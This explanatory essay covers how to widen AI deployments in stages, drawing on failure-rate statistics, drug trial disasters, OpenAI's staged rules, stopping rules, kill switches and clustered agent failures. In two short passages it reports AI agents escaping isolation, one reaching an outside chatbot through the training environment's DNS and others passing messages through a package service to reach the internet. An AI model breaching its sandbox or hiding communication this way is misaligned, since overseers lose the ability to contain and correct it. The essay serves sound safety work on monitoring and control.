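The operator doesn't know $q$, so they use the value that makes this chance highest. Suppose $\theta$ is 90 percent and the system has had 1,000 clean uses. For a next stage of 1,000 uses, the worst case is a failure rate of about one in 1,400, because a system with a much higher rate would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower rate would probably not fail in the next 1,000 uses. The table gives the worst case for stages of different sizes.

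| Uses in the next stage | Highest chance of a severe failure |
|---|---|
| 26 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% |

Before the first use, the operator could say only that the chance of failure was at most 10 percent. A clean record therefore justifies a larger trial, and doubling the total number of uses carries a risk of at most 2.6 percent, however long the record is. If each use brings a benefit of 1 and the operator stops at the first severe failure, the next 1,000 uses are worthwhile on average as long as the harm from that failure can't exceed about 37,000 in the same units.

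For an irrecoverable loss, the operator might accept a chance of only one in 1,000 per stage. The next stage could then have 26 uses, and it would take about 270 stages to get from 1,000 uses to a million. This slower expansion may not be safer, because a flawed system is as likely to fail during a million uses split into 270 stages as during a million uses in one. Over a long enough program, the chance of a severe failure approaches the full 10 percent. Small stages help only if people use the time between them to examine near misses, improve the safeguards or decide to stop.

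The result also depends heavily on the initial belief $\theta$. If $\theta$ is 50 percent instead of 90, the risk of doubling the total rises from 2.6 percent to 17 percent. The evidence for $\theta$ has to come from outside the trial, such as from earlier tests or experience with similar systems. A single severe failure refutes the belief that the system is free of them, so the operator can't keep using the same calculation after one occurs.

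### Lessons from first doses in humans

Drug researchers have long experience with widening trials, and a disaster in March 2006 showed them how much the timing matters. Six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukemia and autoimmune disease. Each got one five-hundredth of a dose that had appeared safe in monkeys, and staff gave the doses about ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes of his dose, each man began to suffer a violent immune reaction. Their organs started to fail, but all six survived.

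The trial was small and the first dose seemed very low, but both precautions depended on monkeys reacting like people. An official expert group led by Gordon Duff later recommended that researchers testing high-risk drugs base the first dose on the smallest amount expected to have any biological effect in humans. It also recommended treating one volunteer first and waiting long enough to see a reaction before treating the next, since a gap of a few hours would probably have spared five of the six men in this trial.

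Treating one person first doesn't help if the harm builds up slowly. In a French trial in 2016, volunteers took repeated daily doses of the drug BIA 10-2474 after lower doses had caused no serious harm. One man went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day. The other men in the group received their next dose the following morning, before staff understood how ill he was. He died, and several of the others became seriously ill.

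One precaution for AI systems is to make the pause between stages longer than it takes for a failure to appear and be reported to someone who can act on it. A chatbot's offensive reply may be noticed within hours, while a subtle flaw in code written by an agent could remain hidden for months. A developer who doubles access every week would learn of such a flaw only after many doublings.

Widening an AI trial is only partly like raising a drug dose. A larger dose usually has a stronger effect of a similar kind, and any harm falls mostly on the person who takes it. Expanding an AI trial to ten times as many users may bring in people who want to misuse the system, and they may harm people outside the trial.

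### When a wider trial is a different trial

The conservative calculation assumes that later uses resemble earlier ones, but the next stage often changes the conditions as well as the number of uses. The three stages in OpenAI's November 2026 rules are an example. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes what changes at each stage.

During research, OpenAI runs the model in sealed environments without internet access, because it can't yet rely on the model to behave well. In internal deployment, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. External deployment brings many more users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. Before each step, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards.

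A clean record in the sealed environment therefore can't justify internal use in the way that 1,000 clean uses justify 1,000 more, because the model may never have had a chance to do what it can do at the next stage. Research can also be more demanding than customer use in some respects. Few customers would run as many agents as in OpenAI's example, where 10,000 worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

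*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows how old evidence can still count when conditions change. Suppose a driverless car has a good record in autumn and winter, and its operator wants to rely on that record in spring and summer. The roads are the same, but some dangerous situations will become more common and others less common. To use the old record, the operator must separately judge how likely the new conditions are to be no worse than the old ones.

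Suppose the operator is 99 percent sure that the failure rate was acceptable in winter and 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous. Their confidence that the rate is acceptable in summer could then be as low as 89 percent, and more clean driving in winter can't raise that minimum above 90 percent. Moving a system from a sealed environment to the open internet nearly always increases the danger, so the old record supports very little and the new stage has to start small again.

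Access can also stay limited after a trial ends. OpenAI offers its strongest cyberdefense and life science abilities only to vetted professionals, under programs called Daybreak and Rosalind. This reduces misuse and means there is someone to contact when something goes wrong. But vetted users don't represent the public well, so their good record would be weak evidence for removing the restriction.

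### Stopping rules fixed in advance

An operator who decides during a trial whether a failure is bad enough to stop will have reasons to continue. Customers may depend on the system, competitors may be catching up, and each failure can look like a special case. A stopping rule fixed beforehand removes some of this temptation and can also take the severity of failures into account.

In the running example, one use in 1,000 fails and the operator doesn't know the tail index. Suppose the operator decides to stop if any of the first 20 failures costs more than 1,000. This rule stops the trial 81 percent of the time if the index is 1.1, where use loses money on average, and 18 percent of the time if the index is 2, where use is well worthwhile. That is a decent test from about 20,000 uses. A stricter rule would catch more bad systems but also reject more good ones.

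A rule that stops a trial after a loss does not limit the size of that loss. If losses follow a power law with a tail index of 1.1, about one in 13 failures that cost more than 1,000 also cost more than 10,000. An operator who follows the rule correctly would still stop too late to avoid such a loss, so the trial also needs an exposure cap.

It also matters whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue a trial or those who want to stop it. Under OpenAI's rules from August 2026, monitoring pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is right when a missed failure could do far more harm than an unnecessary stop. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20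 percent as much as the activity it watches.

### From alarm to halt

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a training task that involved searching found that it could send questions to an outside chatbot through the training environment's DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. The job stopped about two and a half hours after that. If the alarm was of the highest priority, the August rule called for a pause about two hours sooner.

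OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers, so that one mistake in the settings would no longer be enough to cause the same failure. This is a good example of how to pause a trial, because the company treated a nearly harmless failure as a reason to look for worse ones and restarted after changing what the models could reach.

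OpenAI's November rules also cover response speed. *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if Control Room itself fails. The halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program.

Suppose a system performs a million tasks a day and a flaw makes it fail one task in every 1,000. It would fail about 104 times in two and a half hours, about 21 times in 30 minutes, and probably not at all in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the system. In September, nearly all the delay came between the alarm and the halt, and a faster switch shortens that delay only if people are ready to use it. OpenAI has removed the human decision for the clearest violations. If monitoring detects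 that a model in training has reached the internet, the job now stops automatically.

Even an instant response can't start until the problem is detected. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another left messages in a service for storing software packages and used it to reach the internet. The service became unstable and went down on July 4, but OpenAI didn't start treating this as a security incident until the next day. A 35-second halt would have made little difference before then. And if one action can release private data or delete the only copy of a database, a halt triggered by an alarm comes too late to prevent the loss.

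### Restricting and withdrawing a released model

After a public release, other people depend on the system, so shutting it down completely may also cause harm. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed that developers prepare several responses in advance: blocking particular users, limiting how often people may use a model, removing certain abilities, prohibiting certain uses, or shutting the model down. A developer that can only shut the model down will hesitate to do so on uncertain evidence.

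One of their scenarios shows how these responses could work together. A company with a long safe record raises the number of requests users can make each hour. The higher limit makes it practical to run agents for long periods, and people soon use them to run a political destabilization campaign and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved, such as emergency services, and spends several months identifying the culprits before raising the limit again.

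The scenario is invented, but it offers two lessons. Widening a trial can mean giving the same users more of the same model, with no new release to prompt a safety review. And the company can act quickly because it has already decided which customers need uninterrupted service. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to arrange fallback systems and write the right to restrict access into their contracts. A hospital whose nurses no longer practice triage has no safe default to return to, so it needs to keep them in practice to be able to stop a trial.

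These rules don't work once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't limit requests, monitor use or install a correction on other people's computers. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their proposal because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

Publishing a model's weights is best treated as the end of the trial, not its last stage. A developer can still learn from how people use the published weights, but can apply the lessons only to the next model. Any evidence for publishing therefore has to come from earlier stages that the developer could have reversed. Evidence from those stages understates the danger, because people who hold the weights can change the model in ways that a hosted version doesn't allow.

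### When failures come in clusters

Sometimes the operator only needs to decide whether a person should take over for a while. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision for agents whose mistakes lead to further mistakes. For example, a coding agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file and then be misled again by the results of that edit.

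They represent this with a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of later ones. With a single kind of incident, the rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \mu + \sum_{s<t} \phi(t-s),$$

where $\mu$ is the baseline rate, which applies when there have been no recent incidents, and $\phi$ is the extra rate caused by an incident at time $s$, which fades as time passes. Suppose an agent with no recent mistakes would take 100 minutes on average to make one, so $\mu$ is 0.01 per minute. Each mistake adds 0.05 per minute at first, and this extra rate shrinks by about 63 percent every ten minutes. Just after a mistake, the rate is six times the baseline. Half an hour later, if nothing else has gone wrong, it is only 25 percent above the baseline.

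In this model, a person should take over when recent incidents have raised the risk by more than the cost of supervision, and return control once their effect has faded. The same number of incidents spread over a week might not justify taking over. Yan and colleagues trained a program to make these decisions. In simulations, it balanced quality, cost and risk better than either constant human direction or constant autonomy, although constant human direction gave the highest quality, at the highest cost.

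Real records give some support to the idea that failures cluster. In 950 test runs of agents working under conflicting goals, about 30 decisions in every 1,000 failed. Accounting for earlier incidents improved the predictions about as much as if the model had given each failure a 15 percent higher probability. The improvement is small, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. A smaller set of coding sessions also suggested clustering. The model assumes that a human takeover breaks up a cluster, but neither dataset shows this.

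The model also holds the severity of incidents fixed, so failures in a cluster are more frequent but no more severe. If a catastrophic failure came without smaller ones first, the supervisor would have no reason to take over until it had happened. The model also assumes that the supervisor sees each incident promptly. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before a person at OpenAI began to check the alarm. With the numbers above, 83 percent of the further mistakes that an incident directly causes would happen within 18 minutes.
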